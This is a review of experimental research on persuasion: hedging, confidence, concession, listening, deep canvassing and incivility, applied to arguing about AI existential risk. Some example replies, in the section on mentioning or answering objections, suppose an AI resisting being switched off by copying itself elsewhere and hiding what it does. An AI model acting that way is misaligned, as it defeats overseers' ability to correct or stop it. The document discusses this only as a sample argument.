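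Across both kinds of source, certain recommendations were more persuasive than uncertain ones (d = 0.18). Someone who read the certain recommendation would be more persuaded than someone who read the uncertain one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if certainty made no difference. So confidence does seem to persuade, but a good argument with a hedge could easily be more persuasive than a poor argument without one.

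Reflective audiences may respond differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The pattern disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Forecasts about advanced AI are very uncertain, so a reflective listener might distrust someone who has no doubts about them. The result concerns perceived expertise, though, and people don't always follow the advice of someone they consider an expert.

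In experiments on several topics published in 2025, stating uncertainty lowered readers' trust when the evidence fitted their existing beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. This suggests that hedging may help more with sceptics than with supporters.

### Giving a number instead

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty. Their five experiments had 5,780 participants in total and covered topics such as immigration and global warming. One ran on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

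Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Unlike a phrase such as "somewhat higher or lower", a range shows how wrong the figure might be. However, these were estimates of facts, such as how many people had migrated. "Between 10% and 30%" in the AI example is a judgement about something that has never happened, and no statistical office can supply the range.

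*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested forecasts, which are closer to the AI case. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, they preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, stating a probability, or saying that one outcome was more likely than another. Those who chose between two advisers were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

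The results separate the uncertainty of a forecast from the confidence of the adviser, which most hedging experiments vary together. An adviser who says "there is a 70% chance of this" admits that the forecast may fail but still sounds knowledgeable. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but this will happen" makes a worse impression, despite the bolder prediction. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from claiming false certainty. In the AI example, this favours the numerical range over the unsure speaker, even though the range is a weaker claim.

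People in these studies were forecasting events they had no reason to feel strongly about, and they knew the outcome was uncertain. Someone who thinks machine takeover is science fiction might see "between 10% and 30%" as made up and absurdly precise. No experiment described here has tested that reaction.

A small advertising experiment also found numbers more persuasive than a hedge. Verhoest and Verbrugge (2016) showed 211 participants claims containing "probably", "undoubtedly" or a figure such as "90% satisfied customers". Claims with "probably" were less persuasive and produced lower purchase intentions than the other two kinds. The figure reported how many customers were satisfied and expressed no doubt, so comparing it with "probably" mainly compares a hedge with extra evidence. Participants remembered claims with "undoubtedly" best but did not notice the word itself.

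### When the uncertain speaker is an AI system

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested different ways for an AI system to express doubt. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

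This may be compatible with Oba and Berger's finding that personal hedges persuade better than general ones. The pronoun seems to strengthen whatever it is attached to, which is an opinion in "I believe" and a doubt in "I'm not sure." The kind of speaker may matter too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* reports that in the published version of the hedging research, personal hedges had less effect when the speaker was a brand. A chatbot is a company's product that talks like a person, and it is an open question whether users respond to it as they would to a brand or to a person.

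In the medical experiment, less persuasion was the better result because some of the system's answers were wrong. But hedging every answer equally would also lower trust in the right ones, so a system should hedge more when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that users given a model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users became better at judging which answers to believe.

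### Soares's case for courage

People who work on AI risk mostly debate hedging as a question of courage. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that listeners take social cues from the speaker. In his view, they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious.

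He also thinks many people in AI policy raise a smaller concern than the one that motivates them because they expect it to be better received. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

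Soares's main evidence is the response to the book, which makes its case bluntly. He and his co-author approached seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Prominent people with whom they had a slight connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also mostly responded well. Soares acknowledges that few celebrities answered cold emails, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public.

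Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, but there was no milder book to compare it with. The endorsers may have liked the argument, respected its authors, or already been worried. The dinner has the same limitation, because the official already held the larger fear before anyone at the table spoke. Both are decent evidence that some influential people will listen to talk of extinction, but they don't show that blunt speech changed anyone's mind.

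Soares's other case is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say much more about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. One drafter concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance went on to talk about AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry. He argues that people who truly expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports, and that listeners notice the mismatch. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

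Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to several parts of this in the comments. He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend it was. He meant people who lean towards a 90% chance of catastrophe but give outsiders a hesitant answer because colleagues who say 25% might call them overconfident. He said these people forget that they are quite sure of something simpler, that companies are building superintelligence with little idea of what they are doing.

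Shlegeris doubted that this happens much. He also thought the dinner story gave evidence about which concerns officials accept, but little about how to voice them. That criticism seems right, and it fits Soares's footnote, where he says that by "cowardice" he means the content of a message, not its tone. But the post begins with tone, so a reader can easily confuse evidence about content with evidence about tone.

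On SB 1047, Shlegeris argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. In his view, opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill with a different focus, not just a stricter one. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill might be less likely to pass but would do more good for public discussion, though he acknowledged that this memory could be hindsight. He also said that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, before some of the advances Shlegeris had in mind.

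### Confident delivery and overstated probability

Another commenter agreed with Soares about shame but rejected his estimate of the danger. This person suggested that a speaker who doesn't believe that building superintelligence means certain death could still say without embarrassment that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Speakers can be confident in this sense without a high p(doom), as long as they make a claim they are prepared to defend.

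The experiments support that part of the advice best. Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept a probability from an adviser who seems confident in it, and Løhre and colleagues found a small advantage for certainty in general. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courageous speech use "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his bad examples use phrases like "we can all agree". Oba and Berger would call "I don't think" a personal hedge, and in their studies personal phrasing made speakers seem more confident.

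None of this justifies stating a higher probability than one believes. Someone who believes the risk is 20% may alarm listeners more by saying the harm "will" happen, but they would be saying something they believe is probably false. The experiments also measured reactions to travel articles and restaurants, and only within minutes, so they don't show how a lawmaker would react to hearing "certain" this year and again after a few uneventful years.

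Experiments on hedges can't test Soares's claim about content. "AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon" and "AI could kill everyone" contain the same hedge but describe different dangers. To find out which danger listeners take more seriously, researchers would have to vary the danger and keep the manner of speaking the same.

Some of the caution that Soares wants people to drop may reflect their actual views rather than a lack of courage. One commenter wrote that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly say that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because many of the ways it might stop could leave the world worse off. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who said the same of the Shah's regime and were right about it, but did not foresee what would replace it. Soares's supporters in the thread answered that such people often do wish the race would stop, but outsiders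 hear only their objections to stopping it. The commenter admitted to sometimes voicing only the objections, and resolved to state the wish more often.

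## Does it help to acknowledge, concede and listen?

Speakers can respond to another person's view by restating it fairly, agreeing with part of it or asking why the person holds it. In experiments, this reliably makes the speaker better liked but mostly doesn't affect the listener's opinion, although scholars and campaigners widely believe that it makes people easier to persuade.

### Which words sound receptive?

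Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, built an algorithm that scores how open a piece of writing seems to opposing views. They trained it to find the words and phrases that readers rate as open in what people write when they disagree. They used readers' ratings because writers are poor judges of their own openness. When government executives discussed contentious policies, the algorithm's scores and ratings from their discussion partners predicted who would be considered a good teammate or adviser, but the executives' ratings of themselves did not.

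A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, reports the weights in an updated version of the algorithm. A positive weight means the feature makes a text seem more receptive.

| Feature | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and acknowledgement | "you are right", "I understand" | 0.26 each |
| Hedges and marks of subjectivity | "perhaps", "I think" | 0.04 to 0.05 |
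| Positive emotion | "great" | 0.03 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | about 0 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.01 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| Limiting adverbs | "just", "only", "simply" | −0.05 |
| Negations | "never", "would not" | −0.07 |

Agreement and acknowledgement each have five to seven times the weight of a hedge, so a speaker who hedges everything but never mentions the other person's view will seem only slightly more receptive. Stating disagreement openly makes a speaker seem less receptive, but the effect is small by comparison. On these weights, "I see your point about the off switch, but I don't agree" should still seem fairly receptive.

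Yeomans and colleagues also found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is a correlation, and it may arise because editors who propose modest changes write more politely and also annoy fewer people. To test for a causal effect, the researchers turned the algorithm's findings into a short "receptiveness recipe" and taught it to writers. Other people were more eager to work with the writers who followed it, and rated their messages as more persuasive. Those ratings don't show that any reader changed their mind about the topic.

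The effect on the conversation itself is better established. In the follow-up, whose studies had 17,184 participants in total, training one person in receptive language led an untrained political opponent to use more of it too, rather than to see the speaker as weak and push harder. One receptive feature could also prompt different ones in reply, such as more agreement in response to hedging. A single receptive message also improved what opponents thought of the writer and of the writer's political side.

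### Mentioning an objection or answering it

Acknowledging someone's view usually means repeating their argument, and how the speaker then responds to it seems to matter more than the courtesy. Suppose someone says, "If an AI system misbehaves, we can just switch it off." One possible reply doesn't mention switching it off: "A capable system would have reasons to resist anyone who interfered with its goal."

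A second reply acknowledges the point about switching the system off, then gives a counterargument: "I see your point about switching it off. Every computer has a power supply, and engineers shut down faulty systems every day. Still, a capable system would have reasons to resist."

A third reply acknowledges the point about the off switch and answers it: "I see your point about switching it off, and that would work if the system ran on one machine and misbehaved openly. But if it has copied itself elsewhere, switching off the first machine won't stop it. And if it hides what it is doing, nobody will know to switch it off."

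The second and third replies are both two-sided messages, and they are about equally courteous. O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, summarised in O'Keefe (2002), *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, suggests they would have opposite effects. Compared with messages that ignored opposing arguments, messages that refuted them were more persuasive across 42 studies (correlation r = 0.08), while messages that only mentioned them were less persuasive across 65 studies (r = −0.05).

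Both effects are small. If half of all listeners are persuaded, r = 0.08 corresponds to persuading 54% of those who hear the objection answered and 46% of those who hear it ignored. When the objection is only mentioned, the figure is 47.5%, compared with 52.5% when it is ignored. On topics other than advertising, the meta-analysis found greater credibility only for speakers who answered the objection, not for those who mentioned it without answering.

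O'Keefe's explanation is that a speaker who raises an objection without refuting it gives the audience a reason to disagree. Most of these studies tested one-way messages, which may have introduced some readers to the objection. Someone who has just objected that an AI could be switched off already has that objection in mind, so repeating it back to them should do less harm than raising it in a speech, although the meta-analysis isn't enough to confirm this.

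Results also vary widely around the average. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled the same 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and found an overall correlation of −0.002, because the benefit of answering opposing arguments and the harm of mentioning them without answering almost exactly cancel out. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. In the terms used above, a new study could plausibly find a two-sided message beating a one-sided one by about 64% to 36%, or losing by as much.

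This interval is too wide for answering objections alone, because it covers both kinds of message. But separating the cases usually leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 average effects of message choices, each under one specified condition, such as a particular kind of audience, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. Answering objections will probably make a message more persuasive, but it will sometimes make it less so.

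A speaker with one minute left would probably do better to give another piece of evidence than to concede a point. Of the 30 message design choices O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, only two had prediction intervals that excluded zero, and one of these was using more evidence rather than less (r = 0.225, interval 0.040 to 0.395).

These results may also explain part of the success of concession on ChangeMyView. Many of the conceding replies that won deltas probably went on to answer the point, like the third reply about the off switch. If so, a forum study that counts concessions would overstate their effect, because some of it came from the answers that followed.

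### Stories on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is the best-known attempt to change minds by listening. Canvassers knock on a stranger's door and ask what the person thinks about an issue and what considerations they see on each side. They don't judge the answers. They also tell a story about someone the issue affects and invite the person to describe an experience of their own.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published the first prominent test in 2016, involving 501 people in South Florida. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations durably reduced prejudice, but they combined so many elements that nobody could tell which had worked. For example, some voters may have changed their views because they learned who transgender people are.

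Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, therefore ran three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. The first, about unauthorized immigrants, compared a conversation containing only arguments with one that added a non-judgmental exchange of stories to the same arguments. The arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The conversation with stories had an effect of d = 0.08, which lasted at least four months.

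On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, d = 0.08 is a shift of 2 points. That is a small effect for a long conversation, although the effects of most attempts to reduce prejudice wear off within days. The other two experiments concerned transgender people and tested cheaper versions of the method. In one, some canvassers showed a video of someone else's story instead of telling their own, and the effect was 0.08. In the other, canvassers phoned instead of visiting, and the effect was 0.04.

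The arguments-only conversation didn't change voters' answers, which makes a demand effect less likely. A friendly canvasser visited those voters too, and they could guess just as easily which answer the canvasser wanted.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation has two parts. The first is that people resist arguments partly because giving in means admitting a mistake and feeling manipulated, and a story gives them less to argue with. Someone told that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that immigrants will still compete for jobs, but it is hard to rebut what happened to a particular person. The second part is listening, which is supposed to make people feel secure enough to consider another view. All three experiments combined stories with listening, so the results couldn't show whether both were necessary.

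### Listening without a story

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effect of listening from that of telling a story. Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States, again about unauthorized immigration. For each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the canvasser to tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, to practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening, to do both, or to do neither.

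The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and these effects were still present at the last measurement, five weeks later. Good listening improved what participants thought of the canvasser and made them think harder about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive when the canvasser made no special effort to listen.

This is strong evidence. The experiment was large, and Broockman and Kalla, who helped run it, got a result that counts against half of their own explanation for deep canvassing.

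Listening made people think harder without changing their minds. These results are compatible because closer thought favours good arguments over weak ones, as O'Keefe reports from many experiments, but can also help people find more reasons to disagree.

The experiment didn't test whether good listening keeps strangers talking long enough to hear the story. Its participants had joined a study and were already on the call, whereas people approached at their front door can close it. If listening keeps them talking, it could still matter a good deal in the field. The comparison conversations lacked high-quality listening but weren't rude, so the result doesn't justify interrupting people or sneering at them.

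An AI system can hold a similar conversation. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found immediate effects of 0.12 for prejudice and 0.14 for policy, somewhat larger than those in the doorstep experiments. Exchanges in which the AI told an immigrant's story best predicted a change.

These findings are hard to apply to arguments about AI existential risk. People making those arguments can listen, but the part that worked was a true story about someone the issue had already affected, and no AI takeover has happened. They do have stories about AI systems misbehaving in tests, which may or may not have the same effect.

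### Politer arguments about guns

Courteous people may make different arguments from blunt people, which would make the effect of courtesy itself hard to isolate. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) came close to varying only courtesy. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In some chats, an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, intercepted one person's messages every other turn and offered three rewordings.

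One rewording restated the other person's point to show that the writer had understood it. Another affirmed that the other person was entitled to their view, with phrases such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third only made the message more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original.

People accepted about two-thirds of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions. The accepted versions contained more acknowledgement, agreement, hedging and positive emotion than the originals, but covered the same topics in the same proportions.

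Partners of people who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect opponents' views and let opponents argue for them. In chats long enough for four rounds of suggestions, this gain was about 6 points. The people using the assistant didn't rate their own conversations any better, which makes sense because their partners had no assistant. But their reciprocity scores rose about as much as their partners' did.

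Opinions about gun laws shifted slightly in all the chats, and no more in those with the assistant. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted to improve conversations without steering anyone's opinion. The result is disappointing for someone trying to persuade, because a roughly average amount of acknowledgement, given to a real opponent at the right moments, earned respect but no extra change in opinion.

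However, the participants weren't trying especially hard to change each other's minds, and the rewordings didn't change the quality of their arguments. The experiment therefore can't rule out that courtesy helps strong arguments in particular, though it does count against the idea that courtesy persuades by itself.

### Asking people to argue the other side

A speaker can ask someone to try arguing for the opposite view instead of acknowledging the one they hold. In theory, people are more convinced by arguments they come up with themselves, and classroom debates that assign students to the side they reject have reduced polarization.

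In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tried this with 527 people in the United States, most of whom argued with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The topics included postal voting and oil drilling. Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it. Others had to defend the view they rejected while the chatbot argued for the one they held.

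People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side's position than the second group did (d = 0.20), and their feelings about the two sides also converged more (d = 0.21). Zhu and colleagues had expected the second group to soften more. The first group probably softened more because they spent about a quarter of an hour reading good arguments against their opinion. The second group had a fluent chatbot agree with what they already thought, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from reconsidering.

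People who argued against their own view understood the other side less well at the time than people who did the same exercise by writing an essay alone (d = 0.53). Over the following two weeks, they seemed to become slightly better at taking other perspectives. Zhu and colleagues treat that result as a lead to follow up. It comes from an unplanned analysis, and the comparison with essay writers is based on 10 people. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view didn't do so, which probably weakened any benefit.

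The chatbot's manner also varied. In half of the conversations it debated to win, using phrases such as "No offense, but", and in the other half it looked for common ground, using phrases such as "Help me see what I'm missing". Among people defending their own view, the gap in how they felt about the two sides shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after debates and 0.27 after conversations that sought common ground, which was not a significant difference.

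The collaborative manner did help people who were arguing against their own view. Their feelings about the two sides converged more after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26). They may have needed the encouragement because their task was harder and less comfortable. Zhu and colleagues tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

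### What goodwill is worth

The gun-law chats offer little evidence that people who feel respected will keep talking. Much advice on listening rests on the hope that they will, and that they will eventually concede something. About 44% of participants had a full-length chat whether or not anyone in it used the assistant. Those chats ended after a set number of turns, so they can't show whether people would have liked to continue.

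There is better evidence that receptiveness makes people willing to start a conversation. In a 2023 experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, people trained in receptiveness who knew their opponent had been trained too were 50% more willing to discuss the subject. The trained participants were also as persuasive as people told to be as persuasive as possible. That is a decent argument for courtesy even if it doesn't help persuade anyone, because it doesn't seem to make speakers less persuasive. Someone who believes an AI can always be switched off probably won't change their mind because a speaker understood them, but they may agree to hear the speaker's answer.

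None of these experiments followed participants for long enough to show whether goodwill later leads them to concede anything. The goodwill may also fade. Argyle and colleagues found no trace of the extra respect for opponents when they contacted their participants again nearly three months later. But the small changes of opinion that Kalla and Broockman produced with stories were still there four months later.

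## What does incivility do to the opponent and to onlookers?

Courtesy makes a speaker better liked but doesn't change opinions much. Rudeness makes the speaker less liked and the argument seem less rational, yet when researchers measured opinions before and after a message, rude messages persuaded about as well as polite ones.

An insult in a public argument also reaches people other than its target. If someone writes "Only an idiot would trust the off switch" under an article about AI, it may be read by people who trust the off switch, undecided people, and people who already agree with the writer. These groups may react differently.

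### The people insulted

In *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion* (Popan, Coursey and colleagues, 2019), liberals and conservatives read made-up online forum discussions about politics and judged the other side's arguments. The researchers separately varied whether the discussion was civil and whether its arguments were strong. The three experiments had 356 participants in total, according to *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* (Dolan, 2019).

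Incivility made the discussion seem much less rational, even when the arguments were strong. When it was especially severe, participants also thought the opposing side as a whole was less rational. If the same happens in arguments about AI, one contemptuous commenter could make worried people as a group look like poor reasoners.

These ratings of arguments don't show whether anyone changed their opinion. *Uncivil yet persuasive?* (Vargiu, Nai and Valli, 2024) measured opinions directly. In Switzerland, 1,340 people rated their view on a controversial question about gender or sex from 0 to 10, before and after reading an online discussion. The argument stayed the same, but the two sentences before it were either respectful ("I understand that people might have different views, but I cannot agree") or contemptuous ("this is insane!!!"). In the United States, about 1,800 people read three tweets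 by a fictional candidate for Congress, who in the rude version dismissed every other opinion as "just bullshit".

Vargiu and colleagues predicted that rudeness would make the messages less persuasive, but found no overall difference in either country. The American difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and the sample was probably large enough to detect one of 0.15. People who disagreed with the message, and so were the targets of the contempt, were no harder to persuade when it was rude.

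However, the incivility was fairly mild. The rude versions mostly attacked opinions, and nobody replied to participants or called them idiots. Someone insulted by name in public by an opponent has more to lose by giving in.

The experiments also had everyone read the whole message, so they couldn't measure whether people would leave an argument. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to post or comment. They used a mobile app with a social media feed, where GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, played the other users. Those who saw an uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, although they wrote more posts of their own. The drop in comments is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade people through back-and-forth discussion.

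### Rude comments about nanotechnology

The best-known experiment on bystanders, reported in *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), concerns the risks of an emerging technology. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to read a blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. Below the post were comments, supposedly from other readers, some welcoming the technology and others wary of it.

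Half the participants saw civil comments, and the other half saw comments that made the same points with name-calling or swearing, such as "You're stupid if you're not thinking of the risks for the fish". Everyone then answered questions about how risky the technology was. Brossard and Scheufele (2013) report 1,183 participants in *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories*. *Trolls win* (2013), a press release from their university, gives 2,338, perhaps because the experiment was part of a larger survey.

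The rude comments polarized readers' views of nanotechnology. Supporters and opponents who saw civil comments went on feeling as they had before, but among those who saw rude comments, perceptions of risk differed more sharply according to prior support for the technology and religiosity. Highly religious readers of the rude comments were more likely than less religious ones to see the technology as risky.

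The researchers have described the direction of the effect inconsistently. According to the press release, name-calling could raise or lower the risk people perceived, depending on their prior view. But Brossard and Scheufele write that a personal attack was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater. Brossard also told the public broadcaster KPBS (2013) that readers of the rude comments turned against the technology. The invented risk ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how both patterns count as polarization.

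| | Supporters | Opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil comments | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Rude comments, if both groups move | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| Rude comments, if only opponents move | 40 | 70 | 55 |

In both cases the gap grows from 20 points to 30, but the average reader becomes more worried only in the second. Anderson and colleagues report polarization and no general rise in fear in the abstract of the published paper. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that nasty comments make people afraid of a technology. Because both sides were rude, it also can't show that insults help the side that uses them.

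Anderson and colleagues suggest that when readers find a discussion hostile, they judge the issue by the values they already hold instead of the information they are given. They chose nanotechnology because few people know much about it, and thought familiarity with a topic might weaken the effect.

A replication at the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), found nearly the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 162 people to read comments about either nanotechnology or nuclear power. Rude comments had no detectable effect on views of nanotechnology. They did affect how risky people thought nuclear power was, depending on their prior attitudes, even though nuclear power is the more familiar technology. But with only about 80 people per technology, the study could easily have missed a real effect on nanotechnology or found one on nuclear power by chance. The nasty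 effect is plausible, but one large experiment and one small, partly contradictory replication don't establish it.

There is more evidence that incivility lowers onlookers' trust in politics. *The New Videomalaise* (Mutz and Reeves) reports three laboratory experiments in which watching politicians disagree on television did not lower trust unless they were rude. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) pools 35 studies and finds an average loss of trust of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). The true loss may be smaller, because studies that found no effect appear to have gone unpublished. The loss was greater for video than for other media.

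This could matter for AI risk because many proposals for reducing it depend on governments. A viewer of an uncivil televised debate might leave with the same p(doom) but less faith that politicians could do anything useful about the risk.

### The speaker's own side

Frimer and Skitka (2018) tested the common claim that politicians who insult their opponents give their supporters what they want. Their paper, *The Montagu Principle*, is named after an eighteenth-century writer who said that civility costs nothing and buys everything. It combines observational studies of Congress and President Trump with four experiments on 4,837 people, using real exchanges between Trump and his adversaries and a speech by a fictional politician.

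Civility sometimes helped the speaker's reputation and never harmed it. Even people who called themselves "diehard supporters" of Trump thought better of him after he answered a personal attack civilly. Rude remarks damaged the speaker's reputation, mainly by making them seem less warm, but had little effect on the target's reputation or on who people thought had won the exchange.

Supporters can disapprove of someone's manners and remain just as convinced of the cause, so this doesn't show that insults weaken anyone's beliefs. In the Swiss experiment by Vargiu and colleagues, people who already agreed with a message found the rude version slightly less persuasive (d = 0.12), but this result didn't replicate in the American experiment.

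Some listeners may respond well to rudeness. In the American experiment, rude messages had an advantage among people with strongly populist attitudes, who see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. The rude message's relative performance was about 1.2 points better among the most populist participants than among the least populist, on a scale of opinion change from −10 to 10. Vargiu and colleagues had predicted this effect, which makes it more credible, but they had also predicted it in Switzerland and did not find it there.

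They also conclude, on thin evidence, that rudeness works better on people with "darker" personalities, such as those high in psychopathy. In Switzerland they tested eight personality traits across three sets of messages, or 24 combinations, and highlighted three results with p-values below 0.10, when chance alone would produce two or three. In the United States the result for psychopathy was again marginal (p = 0.096), and only for messages that people disagreed with.

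### What harsh speech might achieve

Someone could accept that insults lose goodwill and still think they are worth it. A speaker who believes that a company may get everyone killed, but discusses it as politely as a minor disagreement, can seem not to mean it. On this view, anger signals that the danger is urgent, draws attention to it and rallies people who are already worried.

None of the experiments described here measured whether insults make a danger seem more urgent. The closest evidence, from Frimer and Skitka, offers little support for the idea, because rudeness made more difference to how warm speakers seemed than to how honest or dominant they seemed. Speakers can also convey urgency without insulting anyone.

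The evidence on attention is mixed. Vargiu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which incivility attracted attention, but Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer found that incivility reduces people's interest in what a politician has to say. Both findings can be true, since people may watch a quarrel without wanting to hear more from the person who started it.

Even so, a rude speaker might help more polite allies. PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire* mentions the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups lead observers to support its moderate ones. An activist who calls AI researchers murderers might make a colleague who asks for safety tests sound reasonable. Whether incivility has this effect is an open question. Popan and colleagues found that severe rudeness made the whole opposing side seem less rational, which suggests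 it could hurt polite allies instead.

Vargiu and colleagues cite one study in which incivility mobilized supporters. But across the experiments that Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg pooled, its average effect on political participation was almost zero (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.08). Some supporters could still have become more active while others gave up, because these effects would cancel out in the average.

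In an experiment with 413 people in Hong Kong, Liang (2022) found that expressing disagreement uncivilly made the writers angrier. A commenter who feels fired up after posting an insult therefore can't assume that readers on the same side feel the same.

Harsh words might also show commitment. PsyPost's *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* covers research based on this idea, involving more than 1,700 American conservatives. A costly signal is convincing because it requires a sacrifice that a less committed person wouldn't make, in this case losing the support of people outside the party. The researchers compared inflammatory posts about guns with conciliatory ones, and they think the inflammatory posts show that a candidate is fit to represent the party. Harsh words might similarly help someone become a leader among people who already fear AI, but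 they wouldn't make more people fear it.

### How civil exchanges turn hostile

Some people who insult an opponent began politely. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, looked for early warning signs of personal attacks in 635 pairs of conversations between Wikipedia editors. Both conversations in a pair started civilly on the same discussion page, but only one later included a personal attack, made by one of the first two participants. The researchers compared the two conversations' opening comments and first replies.

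| | More common before an attack | More common when the conversation stayed civil |
|---|---|---|
| First comment | Direct questions, such as "Why's there no mention of it?"; sentences that begin with "you" | Greetings, thanks and hedges |
| First reply | "You" and other second-person pronouns | Sentences that begin with "I" or "we" |

The results for direct questions, "you" and greetings remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but those for thanks and for one measure of hedging in the first comment did not. So there is some evidence that hedges are associated with calmer conversations, though experiments give little reason to think hedging makes an argument more persuasive.

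When the future attacker had opened the conversation, the other editor was also unusually likely to answer bluntly with "you", perhaps to push back against a hint of aggression. But these are correlations. An editor who asks "Why did you delete this?" may already be annoyed enough to attack somebody, in which case softer wording would only have hidden the annoyance for a while.

The early signs that a conversation will turn hostile are also weak. A model was given the first exchange from each of two paired conversations, one of which later turned hostile. Using politeness and the type of opening comment, it picked the right one 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs.

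Newer models can follow a conversation as it develops and predict whether it will turn hostile, but they still make many mistakes. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on ChangeMyView discussions, half of which ended with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility. The most accurate model was right 71% of the time. It flagged 76% of the discussions that turned hostile, but also 34% of those that didn't.

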